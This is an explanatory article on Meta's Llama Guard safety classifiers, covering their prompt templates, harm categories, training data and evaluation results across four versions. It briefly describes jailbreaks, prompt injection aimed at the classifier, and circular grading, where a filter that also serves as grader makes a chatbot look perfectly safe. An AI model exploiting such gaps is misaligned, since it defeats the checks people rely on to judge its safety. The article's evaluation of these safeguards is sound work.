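# Llama Guard: Meta's Safety Classifiers and Their Model Cards, Versions 1 to 4

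## The first Llama Guard, December 2023

Llama Guard is a series of language models that Meta trained to label messages in a chatbot conversation as safe or unsafe. Meta released the versions between December 2023 and April 2025 with open weights (parameters), so others can download, run and change the models.

A model of this kind is called a safety classifier, or guard model. It runs alongside the chatbot, and developers can use it at two points in each exchange. Prompt classification labels the user's message before it reaches the chatbot. Response classification labels the chatbot's answer, with the user's message as context, before the user sees it. If the label is "unsafe", the developer's software can block the message or answer. Response classification may still work when a user has tricked the chatbot into ignoring its safety training, which is known as a jailbreak.

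Meta announced the first version on 7 December 2023, as part of a collection of open safety tools. In *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023), Meta advised developers to filter all inputs to and outputs from a language model, and offered Llama Guard for this purpose. It published Llama Guard with a research paper and a model card, which is a short document that a developer releases with a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format. A card would take one or two pages to describe the model's purpose, training data, test results and known problems, and would break down the results by groups of people, since an average can hide errors that fall mostly on one group. Meta's card for the first Llama Guard is less detailed, covering the purpose, the training data and the harm categories, with one table of overall scores. The results by category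 and most of the limits are only in the paper.

In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues found four faults in Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation API and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety, which companies already used to moderate online content. None of the tools treated the user and the assistant differently, although users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it. Each tool enforced a fixed policy. Developers could reach the tools only through an API, a connection to the provider's servers, so they could not train them further on their own examples. All of the tools ran on small models, which were less capable than the large language models of the time.

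### The input and the answer

Llama Guard generates text like any other language model, so Meta wrote the classification task as an instruction. The input has four parts:

1. the task type, which is to check either the user's messages or the assistant's (Meta's template uses the word "Agent" for the assistant);
2. the guidelines, a numbered list of harm categories with a plain description of what each one forbids and allows;
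3. the conversation;
4. the output format.

The first line of the output should be "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories, such as O3. The full template is in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. To check a user's message, the developer must leave the assistant's reply out of the conversation.

The model card gives an example in which a user asks how to kill a process in Linux (stop a running program) and the assistant explains the command. The developer sets the role to "Agent" and pastes in the categories and both messages, and Llama Guard returns "safe". A filter that searched for the word "kill" would probably have blocked this exchange, but the violence category covers helping with or encouraging violence, and the reply doesn't do either.

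In Inan and colleagues' example of a harmful case, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. When the role is set to "User", the template contains only the question and the correct output is "safe", so the developer would let the question through. When the role is set to "Agent", the template contains both messages and the correct output is "unsafe" followed by O3, the code for criminal planning, so the developer would block the answer.

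Behind the word "safe" or "unsafe" there is also a score. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for every possible next token it computes a number called a logit. Both "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in the vocabulary that Llama Guard uses, so the first token settles the verdict. If *u* is the logit for "unsafe" and *s* the logit for "safe", the score is

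score = e^*u* / (e^*u* + e^*s*)

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies this formula to guard models in general. With *u* = 3 and *s* = 1, the score is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or 0.88. A developer would block this message with a threshold of 0.5 but let it pass with a threshold of 0.9.

Liu and colleagues found that the first Llama Guard's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so a score of 0.88 does not reliably mean an 88% chance that the message is unsafe. They sorted each classifier's predictions by confidence and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy. For the first Llama Guard, the gap averaged 28.5 percentage points over seven sets of prompts and 22.7 over four sets of responses. On the set of prompts that they plotted, most of its predictions had a confidence above 90%. A developer therefore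 has to choose the threshold by testing on labelled messages.

### Six categories and 13,997 examples

The table gives the six categories, in shortened form, with the number of prompts and responses that Meta's labellers put in each.

| Category | Forbids | Allows | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O1 Violence and hate | Helping with or encouraging violence; slurs and demeaning remarks about groups | Discussing violence and hate, including their history | 1,750 | 1,909 |
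| O2 Sexual content | Sexually explicit conversation | Sex education, sexual health | 283 | 347 |
| O3 Criminal planning | Helping with or condoning crimes such as theft or kidnapping | Explaining how crimes happen, without usable detail | 3,915 | 4,292 |
| O4 Guns and illegal weapons | Helping with or encouraging weapons crimes | Discussing firearms and the arguments about owning them | 166 | 222 |
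| O5 Regulated or controlled substances | Encouraging or assisting the trade, use or illegal making of drugs, and the use of alcohol and tobacco | General facts about composition, effects and manufacture | 566 | 581 |
| O6 Self-harm | Encouraging it or describing methods | Statistics and general information | 89 | 96 |
| Safe | | | 7,228 | 6,550 |

The self-harm category is unusually strict. If a user hints at an intention to harm themselves, any reply other than a pointer to health resources counts as a violation, even a wholly supportive one. Inan and colleagues present the list of categories as a sample, and Meta adds on the model card that the list does not necessarily match the company's internal policies.

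Inan and colleagues built the dataset from conversations that Anthropic, another AI developer, had published for research on harmlessness, keeping only the first human message of each. An internal Llama model then wrote new replies, some cooperative and some refusing, and Meta's red team (staff who look for ways to make models misbehave) labelled every prompt and every reply. The result was 13,997 pairs, split randomly 3:1 into roughly 10,500 for training and 3,500 for testing.

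Meta describes the training data slightly differently in the model card, where it says the data also included red-team examples collected in house and totaled about 13,000 examples. Meta has not published the data, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Some categories have very few prompts. Criminal planning accounts for 28% of the prompts and self-harm for 0.6%, which is about 67 self-harm prompts for training and a couple of dozen for testing.

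Meta started from Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three Llama 2 models, to keep the classifier's running costs low. It trained the model for 500 steps, or about one pass through the training data, on a single machine with eight GPUs.

Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard to follow the list of categories in its guidelines, so that developers could adapt the model by editing the list. A developer who runs a crime fiction site, for example, might delete the violence category, and the classifier should then pass violent text. But a model that saw the same six categories in every training example could learn to ignore the list and flag whatever it had always flagged. In some examples, the researchers therefore removed a random number of categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category that the text did violate and changed the label to "safe",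 so that advice on stealing a tiger becomes a safe example when criminal planning is missing from the list. They also shuffled the category numbers, so that O3 could mean theft in one example and drugs in the next, and the model had to take the code from the list instead of memorising it. The paper does not compare the model with one trained without these changes, so it is unclear how much they helped.

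### How to read the scores

A test of a safety classifier yields four counts: unsafe items it flags (true positives, TP), safe items it flags (false positives, FP), unsafe items it misses (false negatives, FN) and safe items it passes (true negatives, TN). The usual measures are ratios computed from these counts.

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of unsafe items that the classifier flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged items that are in fact unsafe.
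- False positive rate (FPR) = FP / (FP + TN), the share of safe items that it wrongly flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, from 0 to 1.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, use an example with 20 items. If 5 of 20 messages are unsafe and the classifier flags 3 of those along with 6 safe ones, recall is 3/5 (0.6), the false positive rate is 6/15 (0.4), precision is 3/9 (0.33), and F1 is 0.43. If 10 of the 20 are unsafe, and recall and the false positive rate stay the same, the classifier flags 6 unsafe messages and 4 safe ones. Precision rises to 0.6 only because a larger share of the messages is unsafe.

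All four measures depend on the threshold. To remove that dependence, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and measure the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). A perfect classifier scores 1. Random guessing scores the share of unsafe items in the data, which is 0.25 in the first example above, 0.5 in the second, and about 0.48 for Meta's own prompts. Because this baseline varies, AUPRCs from different datasets are not comparable.

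### Results on Meta's own test set

These are the main figures Inan and colleagues reported in December 2023. All are AUPRC scores, compared with those of the tools of that year.

| | Meta's test set, prompts | Meta's test set, responses | OpenAI's dataset | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.945 | 0.953 | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.856 | 0.588 |
| Perspective API | 0.728 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.532 |

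With the threshold at 0.5, Llama Guard had a precision of 0.880 and a recall of 0.864 on Meta's prompts, for an F1 of 0.872. Inan and colleagues also instructed GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, to act as a classifier. It caught more of the unsafe prompts (recall 0.947) but also flagged more safe ones, and its F1 was 0.816.

The paper gives no false positive rate, but the figures imply one of about 11% if the test quarter had the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts as the whole dataset. Nearly half the prompts in that mix are unsafe. In traffic where 7% are unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would put precision below 0.4, so most of the messages the classifier blocked would be harmless.

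The numbers are imprecise for categories with few test messages. The recall figures for self-harm prompts (0.960 for Azure, 0.800 for OpenAI's tool) are consistent with a test of about 25 messages, in which a single message would change recall by four percentage points.

### The advantage of a home policy

Llama Guard has a large lead on Meta's test set, but the test favoured it. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, and the same team labelled both under the policy Llama Guard was trained on. OpenAI's tool was trained on a different policy, whose categories cover hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A request for help buying illegal drugs fits none of these categories, so if the tool allows it, the tool has applied its own policy correctly, but Meta's test counts the result as an error.

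In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) compared their classifier with Perspective. They found that each did better on data labelled under its own categories, which they called "not surprising". They tried to match up the two sets of categories where they could. Inan and colleagues rejected that approach because some categories have no counterpart and two policies can prohibit different content under the same heading.

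Meta's researchers made two allowances for the rival tools. For the overall score, they took the highest score that a rival gave in any of its categories, even if it was the wrong category. If OpenAI's tool flagged a bomb-making request as "violence", for example, it got full credit. For scores by category, they gave Llama Guard the harder task. It had to separate weapons prompts, for instance, from all other prompts, including those that were unsafe for other reasons, while the rivals had to separate them only from safe prompts.

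This is generous, but no scoring rule can make up for a missing category. OpenAI's tool scored 0.035 on weapons prompts and 0.085 on drugs prompts, where guessing would give about 0.02 and 0.07. Llama Guard scored 0.798 and 0.944. Those gaps show that OpenAI's tool was no use for enforcing Meta's policy on weapons and drugs, but not which tool was the better classifier. Meta concedes on the model card that the comparisons are "not exactly apples-to-apples".

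### Results on other people's data

The two public datasets are better evidence, and on them Llama Guard's lead over OpenAI's tool mostly disappears. The lead was 0.18 on Meta's prompts but 0.04 on ToxicChat, and Llama Guard was slightly behind on OpenAI's dataset.

OpenAI's dataset has 1,680 examples labelled under OpenAI's categories, which gave OpenAI's own tool an advantage. Inan and colleagues also used it to test whether a developer can change Llama Guard's policy just by changing the text of the guidelines. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's categories in the input and 0.847 with OpenAI's categories in their place (zero-shot prompting). When they added descriptions and two to four examples for each category (few-shot prompting), the score rose to 0.872, above the 0.856 of OpenAI's tool. The scores rise in the order one would expect if the model uses its guidelines, but the differences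 are small and reported without margins of error. Replacing the entire list of categories added only 0.01, which suggests that most of the score came from a general ability to recognise text that both policies treat as harmful. Llama Guard did worse when it also had to name the right OpenAI category, partly because its training had combined hate and violence in one category.

ToxicChat is closer to a neutral test, since none of the tools had trained on it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 real messages that people had sent to Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, in the spring of 2023. About 7% were toxic. Of the older tools, OpenAI's API at its standard setting caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, and Perspective caught only 2.7%. Llama Guard's score of 0.626 was the best of the three that Meta reported, and well above the 0.07 or so that guessing would give on the full dataset,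 but at that level it still makes many errors.

A developer with labelled data can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on that data. Inan and colleagues fine-tuned both Llama Guard and plain Llama 2 7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the ToxicChat training data. With 20% of the data, about 1,000 messages, Llama Guard performed about as well as Llama 2 did with all of it. They conclude that training on one policy makes it easier to learn another. Part of Llama Guard's advantage may be that it could already produce the words "safe" and "unsafe" in the right format, which plain Llama 2 could not do before fine-tuning. But Llama Guard stayed ahead when both models had the same amount of data, which format alone seems unlikely to explain.

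Meta used both public datasets to test only prompt classification. All the evidence on how well Llama Guard classifies responses, a task Meta said earlier tools had neglected, therefore comes from Meta's own test set.

Comparing classifiers built on different policies remains difficult. When Meta later tested version 1 on the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium, it scored lower. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a newer family of guard models, still finds that safety policies differ across benchmarks and classifiers. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) proposes training classifiers on one policy and testing them on others, and lists Llama Guard among the systems trained and tested on only one policy. That is too harsh for version 1, which was also tested on OpenAI's categories.

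OpenAI has since extended the idea of putting the policy in the input, with open-weight models that reason through whatever policy the developer supplies. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model has an F1 of 82.9% on the OpenAI dataset and 79.3% on ToxicChat. These F1 scores cannot be compared with Llama Guard's AUPRC. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy alone.

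### Limits that Meta stated

Inan and colleagues list several limitations of Llama Guard. Its general knowledge is limited to its training data, so it can misclassify a message that depends on facts outside that data. All of the fine-tuning data and most of Llama 2's pretraining data was in English, and they don't guarantee its performance in other languages. They also don't claim that the training examples cover the whole policy.

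The remaining limits come from building the classifier from a language model. If someone ignores the template and uses Llama Guard as a chatbot, it may produce unsafe text, because Meta gave it no safety training for conversation. Outside contractors who tested it for this found no risks beyond those of plain Llama 2 7B. Llama Guard may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, where a user hides instructions to the classifier inside the message it is supposed to check. The paper mentions this risk but reports no test of it.

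## Llama Guard 2 and the MLCommons hazard categories, April 2024

The first Llama Guard enforced Meta's own policy, which made it hard to compare with other classifiers. For Llama Guard 2, released in April 2024, Meta took most of the categories from outside the company. The model has 8 billion parameters and is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3. It works the same way as version 1.

Meta published a model card for Llama Guard 2 but no research paper. The Hugging Face page for a converted copy of the model, *Meta-Llama-Guard-2-8B-GGUF*, reproduces the card. In it, Meta repeats that each classifier does best on data labelled under its own policy and concludes that the field needs industry standards. Meta hoped that adopting the MLCommons hazard list would encourage other developers to do the same.

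### A taxonomy for testing chatbots

The MLCommons consortium is known mainly for MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI systems. Its working group on AI safety started at the end of 2023 and released a proof of concept for a safety benchmark in April 2024. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark and its taxonomy of 13 hazards. At least eight of its authors worked at Meta.

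The taxonomy was meant to let the benchmark measure how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers for each type of hazard. A small group wrote it over ten weeks, after reviewing more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewing 12 experts from civil society. Each hazard had to involve an activity that is illegal in most of the world, or pose a heightened risk to society or individuals. The working group then wrote 43,090 test prompts for seven of the hazards. It left the other six for later: specialized advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections, defamation and sexual content.

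The standard Meta adopted was unfinished. Four of Llama Guard 2's 11 categories had no MLCommons tests yet, and Vidgen and colleagues warned against using the benchmark to assess the safety of any real system. MLCommons also wrote its definitions for chatbots' responses, but Meta applies them to users' prompts too. The specialized advice category, for example, covers responses that contain medical advice. A user's question contains no advice, so the definition doesn't make clear whether asking about the dose of a medicine is a violation.

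### Llama Guard as the benchmark's grader

To grade 13 chatbots, the working group ran the prompts through them and had the first Llama Guard label all 560,170 responses. Llama Guard flagged 27,045 of them, or 4.8%. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that MLCommons described the classifier as adapted to the MLCommons taxonomy.

Three annotators then checked 660 responses that Llama Guard had flagged and 660 that it had not. They judged only 358 of the flagged responses (54.2%) to be unsafe, along with 88 of the unflagged ones. This is outside evidence on response classification, which Inan and colleagues had measured only on Meta's own data.

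Vidgen and colleagues weighted these results by the share of flagged and unflagged responses, put the accuracy at about 86%, and considered that sufficient for a proof of concept. But the same weighting implies that about 15% of all responses were unsafe, so a grader that passed everything would have been right about 85% of the time. It also implies that Llama Guard caught only about one unsafe response in six. These estimates are rough because the annotators' sample was spread across chatbots and hazards, not random. Still, the benchmark probably missed many unsafe answers. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that its creators collected a list of problems with the benchmark that could give people a false sense of safety.

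Meta's classifier graded the chatbots, and the taxonomy behind the test became the policy of Meta's next classifier. This also makes circular grading possible. If a developer filters a chatbot's answers with the same classifier that later grades them, under the same policy and threshold, the filter removes everything the grader would flag, and the chatbot gets a perfect score however many unsafe answers the classifier misses. This did not happen in the proof of concept, because the working group tested the chatbots without filters. The group also excluded any model used to build Llama Guard from the reference models that set the grades. Meta measured the scores on Llama Guard 2's card separately, on its own labelled data.

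MLCommons replaced the grader in AILuminate, the full benchmark. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain that a single off-the-shelf evaluator could favour its developer's systems. They combined several models and kept the combination secret so that nobody could use it as a filter to get a perfect score. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* still lists Llama Guard as the evaluator for the public demo and as an option for offline practice tests. A good result from Llama Guard in either is weak evidence of safety if the developer already uses it as a filter.

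### The categories in each version

The table shows how the categories correspond. The matches for version 1 are approximate.

| Hazard | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 8B and version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | Parts of O1 and O3 | S1 | S1 |
| Non-violent crimes | Parts of O3, O4 and O5 | S2 | S2 |
| Sex-related crimes | No separate category | S3 | S3 |
| Child sexual exploitation | No separate category | S4 | S4 |
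| Defamation | – | – | S5 |
| Specialized advice | – | S5 | S6 |
| Privacy | – | S6 | S7 |
| Intellectual property | – | S7 | S8 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Part of O4 | S8 | S9 |
| Hate | Part of O1 | S9 | S10 |
| Suicide and self-harm | O6 | S10 | S11 |
| Sexual content | O2 | S11 | S12 |
| Elections | – | – | S13 |
| Code interpreter abuse | – | – | S14 |
| Number of categories | 6 | 11 | 14 |

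The smallest version 3 model has only the 13 MLCommons hazards, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 3 1B*. Meta itself added the code interpreter abuse category, for chatbots that can run programs. It covers attempts to crash the system or break out of its restrictions. The category codes also changed between versions. S5 means specialized advice in version 2 and defamation in version 3, so software that acts on the codes needs changing after an upgrade.

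Version 2 no longer has separate categories for drugs and guns. It includes them under non-violent crimes, where "creating or using regulated substances" and "producing unlicensed firearms" appear alongside fraud, theft and hacking. The list no longer mentions alcohol or tobacco. Indiscriminate weapons have a separate category, which covers only content that helps with or encourages the creation of weapons such as nerve gas, anthrax, nuclear bombs and cluster munitions.

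Llama Guard 2 loosened the self-harm rule. Under version 1, a supportive reply to a suicidal user was a violation if it didn't point to health resources. Version 2 forbids only responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" self-harm, so the same reply counts as safe.

Llama Guard 2 added categories for privacy, intellectual property and specialized advice. Specialized advice covers financial, medical and legal advice, as well as claims that dangerous activities or objects are safe. A medical chatbot would violate this category in normal use, so its developer would have to delete or rewrite it.

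### Elections and defamation

Llama Guard 2 leaves out two of the 13 MLCommons hazards, elections and defamation. Meta explains on the model card that judging such content takes up-to-date facts and the ability to tell whether a claim is true. If a chatbot tells a voter that the polls close at 8 p.m., for example, checking the claim requires information beyond the text itself. For these two hazards, Meta recommends adding other tools, such as a system that looks up relevant documents.

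Meta's reason could also apply to intellectual property, a category it kept, because whether a passage infringes copyright depends on who owns it, which the classifier can't look up either.

Version 3 added both missing categories three months later. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes 14 categories and the model's alignment with the MLCommons taxonomy. Meta warned in the card that detecting hazards that depend on current facts takes more complex systems where accuracy matters. The classifier still relied only on the conversation and its training, so these hazards remained difficult for it to judge.

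MLCommons instead made elections part of specialized advice in AILuminate (Ghosh et al.), reducing the list to 12 hazards. Advice on any subject in that category is acceptable if it comes with a disclaimer, and annotators do not judge whether it is accurate. Defamation remains a separate hazard and still requires a verifiably false claim about a living person.

Meta did not follow this revision. Llama Guard 4 came out after Ghosh and colleagues' paper, on 29 April 2025 according to NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025). Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* still describes the categories as based on the MLCommons taxonomy, but in the definitions Meta supplies for the prompt, elections are a separate category that covers only factually incorrect information, and specialized advice has no exception for disclaimers.

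The same response can therefore violate one policy but not the other. Giving correct voting hours without a disclaimer violates only AILuminate's policy, while giving medical advice with a disclaimer violates only Meta's. In 2026, MLCommons still used its 12 hazard categories, including in a draft benchmark for jailbreaks.

### Training on rewritten policies

Meta started with version 1's training set, relabeled under the 11 categories, and added what it calls hard samples. To make one, it took an existing example and prompted Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, to write a different policy description that would flip the label.

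The card gives no example, but suppose a response explains how to pick a neighbour's lock. It is unsafe under a policy that forbids helping with property crimes. If Llama 2 70B rewrites the policy to forbid only financial crimes, the correct label becomes "safe". Training on both versions should teach the model to use the policy, because a model that ignores it would give the response the same label both times and get one wrong.

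This training is finer-grained than version 1's, in which Meta removed whole categories from the list. A model could learn to handle those removals by checking whether a heading such as "Criminal Planning" was present. When a description is rewritten, the model also has to use what the text under the heading forbids. The method depends on Llama 2 70B, though, because if the new description doesn't reverse the verdict, the example trains the model on the wrong label. Meta doesn't report how often this happened or how the model performs without the hard samples.

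### Results on the new test set

Meta's new internal test set combines version 1's validation data with held-out examples from Meta's safety data for Llama 3. The table gives F1 and the false positive rate (FPR) for this set and three public datasets. All figures are Meta's from April 2024, and the Llama Guard scores use a threshold of 0.5.

| F1 / FPR | Internal test set | BeaverTails | OpenAI's dataset | XSTest |
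|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.665 / 0.027 | 0.599 / 0.035 | 0.737 / 0.079 | 0.737 / 0.079 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.915 / 0.040 | 0.736 / 0.059 | 0.807 / 0.060 | 0.884 / 0.084 |
| GPT-4 | 0.796 / 0.151 | 0.802 / 0.256 | 0.842 / 0.092 | 0.895 / 0.128 |
| OpenAI moderation API | 0.347 / 0.030 | 0.284 / 0.056 | 0.788 / 0.156 | 0.576 / 0.040 |
| MDJudge | – | 0.849 / 0.098 | 0.768 / 0.212 | 0.856 / 0.172 |

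Version 1's F1 of 0.665 on the new test is far below the 0.872 it had on the prompts in its own test. Meta attributes the drop to the new categories, since version 1 had learned six and the new test covers 11. Version 1's low false positive rate fits this explanation, because it means most of the errors were unsafe items it missed. If 30% to 50% of the test items are unsafe, version 1 caught only about half of them and version 2 caught about nine in ten.

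Meta doesn't state which categories it put in version 1's input. If it used the old list, version 1 wasn't told to look for privacy violations, for example, and the comparison was as unfair to it as Meta's earlier test was to OpenAI's tool. If Meta used the new list, the result would be evidence against its earlier claim that developers can change the policy by editing the text. The threshold may also explain part of the gap. Version 1's AUPRC was 0.854, against 0.974 for version 2, so a lower threshold would probably have improved version 1's F1.

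### Missed responses by category

For response classification, the card also gives the share of unsafe responses that Llama Guard 2 missed in each category.

| Category | Share missed |
|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 0.042 |
| Privacy | 0.057 |
| Non-violent crimes | 0.082 |
| Intellectual property | 0.099 |
| Hate | 0.190 |
| Specialized advice | 0.192 |
| Sexual content | 0.229 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.263 |
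| Child exploitation | 0.267 |
| Sex crimes | 0.275 |
| Self-harm | 0.277 |

Llama Guard 2 missed more than a quarter of the unsafe responses in each of four categories, including indiscriminate weapons and child exploitation, where a single miss could do the most harm. Meta counted a response as caught if the model labelled it "unsafe" under any category, even the wrong one, so the missed responses were all labelled "safe".

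The overall F1 score of 0.915 does not show how recall differs between categories. The share of unsafe responses that Llama Guard 2 misses averages 0.18 across the 11 categories, so recall would be 0.82 if every category had the same number of unsafe responses. The overall figures imply a recall of about 0.9, which suggests that most of the test items come from categories the model handles well.

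Meta doesn't give the number of responses per category, so the weaker figures may be based on very few responses. For example, 5 misses out of 19 would produce the 0.263 for weapons, and 4 out of 15 would produce the 0.267 for child exploitation. The ranking of the last four categories is therefore unreliable.

A developer can't easily correct for the weak categories, because Llama Guard 2 gives a single "unsafe" score rather than one for each category. Lowering the threshold catches more weapons responses but also blocks more harmless responses of every kind. Running the model a second time with only the most dangerous categories in the input might work better, though Meta reports no test of this.

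### BeaverTails and other public data

The labels in the public datasets follow policies other than Llama Guard 2's own. On OpenAI's dataset, Llama Guard 2 had a higher F1 and fewer false positives than OpenAI's own tool. GPT-4 had the highest F1 on XSTest and OpenAI's dataset, but it flagged 9% to 26% of the safe items across the three public datasets. Meta takes these results as evidence that Llama Guard 2 adapts well to other policies. Meta doesn't report whether it included those policies in the model's input, so the scores may partly reflect how much they overlap with Llama Guard 2's own policy. Version 1's reported results on XSTest match its results on OpenAI's dataset to three decimals, which may be a copying error.

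Meta found that its training data for Llama Guard 2 overlapped with the test set of BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels, because both draw on the conversations that Anthropic published. Meta therefore split BeaverTails again, following the division between training and test data in Anthropic's original collection. Scores on the usual BeaverTails test set are not comparable with Meta's, and the overlap may inflate them for Llama Guard 2.

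BeaverTails also has a lower bar for calling something unsafe than Meta's policy does. MDJudge, a rival classifier trained on BeaverTails, had an F1 of 0.849 there, compared with 0.736 for Llama Guard 2. When Meta fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on BeaverTails training data, its F1 rose to 0.852. Its false positive rate also rose, from 0.059 to 0.101, so it wrongly flagged about ten safe items in a hundred instead of six. The near tie in F1 suggests that MDJudge's lead came mostly from training on the benchmark's own policy. Meta did not report how the fine-tuned model performed on the MLCommons categories, which a developer would need to know before using it for both.

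## The Llama Guard 3 models and Meta's case for open release, 2024

Meta released Llama Guard 3 8B in July 2024 together with Llama 3.1, a family of language models that could chat in eight languages and use tools such as a search engine. The new classifier had to handle the same languages and tool use. Meta followed it with a 1B version small enough to run on phones and an 11B version that checks conversations about images. Meta also tested how a chatbot's behaviour changes when Llama Guard filters its messages.

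### Eight languages and tool calls

Meta kept the English training data from version 1 and added human and synthetic conversations in French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. A chatbot with safety training refuses most harmful requests, so its answers provide few unsafe examples. Meta therefore used prompts designed to stop the model from refusing, and had Llama 3 label the responses. To reduce false positives, Meta also added harmless requests that chatbots tend to refuse.

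Language models wrote almost all of the tool data. For search, Llama 3 answered prompts using results from the Brave search engine. For code, one model wrote safe and unsafe requests, and another, which had no safety training, wrote programs that complied with them.

Meta found that both people and language models had more trouble labelling prompts than responses, and that people's labels were slightly better than the models', especially for borderline prompts. It used people and Llama 3 together to clean the data. Any consistent mistakes by Llama 3 could still have passed into the classifier.

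The table shows Meta's results for English responses. The first row comes from version 2's card and the others from version 3's.

| | F1 | FPR | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2, April 2024 test | 0.915 | 0.040 | 0.974 |
| Llama Guard 2, July 2024 test | 0.877 | 0.081 | 0.927 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, July 2024 test | 0.939 | 0.040 | 0.985 |
| GPT-4, July 2024 test | 0.805 | 0.152 | – |

Version 2 did worse on the new test, just as version 1 had when Meta tested it on version 2's categories. This may be partly because version 2 was not trained on elections or defamation. But that does little to explain why its false positive rate doubled, so the new test probably also contained harder safe examples. On that test, version 3's false positive rate was half of version 2's. Someone who compared the two cards without noticing the change of test would conclude that version 3 left false positives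 unchanged and improved F1 only slightly.

The results for other languages combine prompts and responses, so they are not directly comparable with the English scores.

| F1 / FPR | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 0.911 / 0.012 | 0.943 / 0.036 |
| German | 0.795 / 0.062 | 0.877 / 0.032 |
| Hindi | 0.832 / 0.062 | 0.871 / 0.050 |
| Italian | 0.681 / 0.039 | 0.873 / 0.038 |
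| Portuguese | 0.845 / 0.032 | 0.860 / 0.060 |
| Spanish | 0.876 / 0.001 | 0.875 / 0.023 |
| Thai | 0.822 / 0.078 | 0.834 / 0.030 |

Meta writes that version 3 performs better "with much lower false positive rates". That is true compared with GPT-4, which wrongly flagged 12% to 21% of safe items in these languages. But version 3 had a higher false positive rate than version 2 in French, Portuguese and Spanish, and its F1 score did not improve in Spanish. The biggest gain was in Italian.

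Version 3 also misses more unsafe responses outside English. Its recall for responses was 0.931 in English and 0.805 in the other languages combined, so it missed about one in 14 in English and one in five in the other languages.

Version 3 had its weakest results on tool calls. For search, it had an F1 of 0.856 and a false positive rate of 0.174, so it wrongly flagged about one harmless item in six. For code interpreter abuse, the figures were 0.885 and 0.125. Version 2 did much worse on both, with a false positive rate of 0.284 for search and 0.670 for code, but Meta had not trained it for either task.

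### A version for phones

Running an 8B classifier on every message takes a lot of computing power, and the model is too large for most phones. Quantization shrinks a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Meta published a copy of the 8B model that uses 8 bits per parameter. The copy is about 40% smaller, and its F1 for English responses is nearly the same (0.936 instead of 0.939).

For phones, Meta started from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model, and shrank it further in four ways:

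- Pruning removes the parts of a network that contribute least. Meta passed about a thousand batches of text through the model, measured how much each layer and each internal unit mattered, and cut the model to 12 layers and 1,123 million parameters.
- Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. The pruned model learned from the scores that Llama Guard 3 8B gave to each possible next token, which carry more information than a bare label of "safe" or "unsafe".
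- Quantization to 4 bits means that each parameter takes up half a byte.
- A smaller output layer saves space because the classifier needs so few words. Llama models choose each token from a vocabulary of about 128,000, but Llama Guard's answers use only 20, such as "safe", "unsafe", "S" and the digits. Meta deleted the connections to all the others, which reduced the layer from 262.6 million parameters to about 41,000.

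After these steps, about 860 million parameters remain. At half a byte each, they take up 430 MB, close to the finished model's 440 MB. Meta reports that the model generates at least 30 tokens per second on an ordinary Android phone, and a verdict needs only a few tokens.

The table shows some of the scores on the card, where "1B-INT4" is the phone version.

| F1 / FPR | 8B | 1B | 1B-INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
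| English | 0.939 / 0.040 | 0.899 / 0.090 | 0.904 / 0.084 |
| German | 0.877 / 0.032 | 0.845 / 0.036 | 0.835 / 0.145 |
| Hindi | 0.871 / 0.050 | 0.680 / 0.057 | 0.564 / 0.114 |
| Portuguese | 0.860 / 0.060 | 0.763 / 0.114 | 0.830 / 0.109 |
| XSTest | 0.884 / 0.044 | 0.821 / 0.068 | 0.737 / 0.152 |

In English, the phone version's F1 score is only slightly lower than the 8B model's, but it wrongly flags twice as many safe responses. It performs much worse in Hindi. Meta recommends the 8B model to developers who have the resources to run it.

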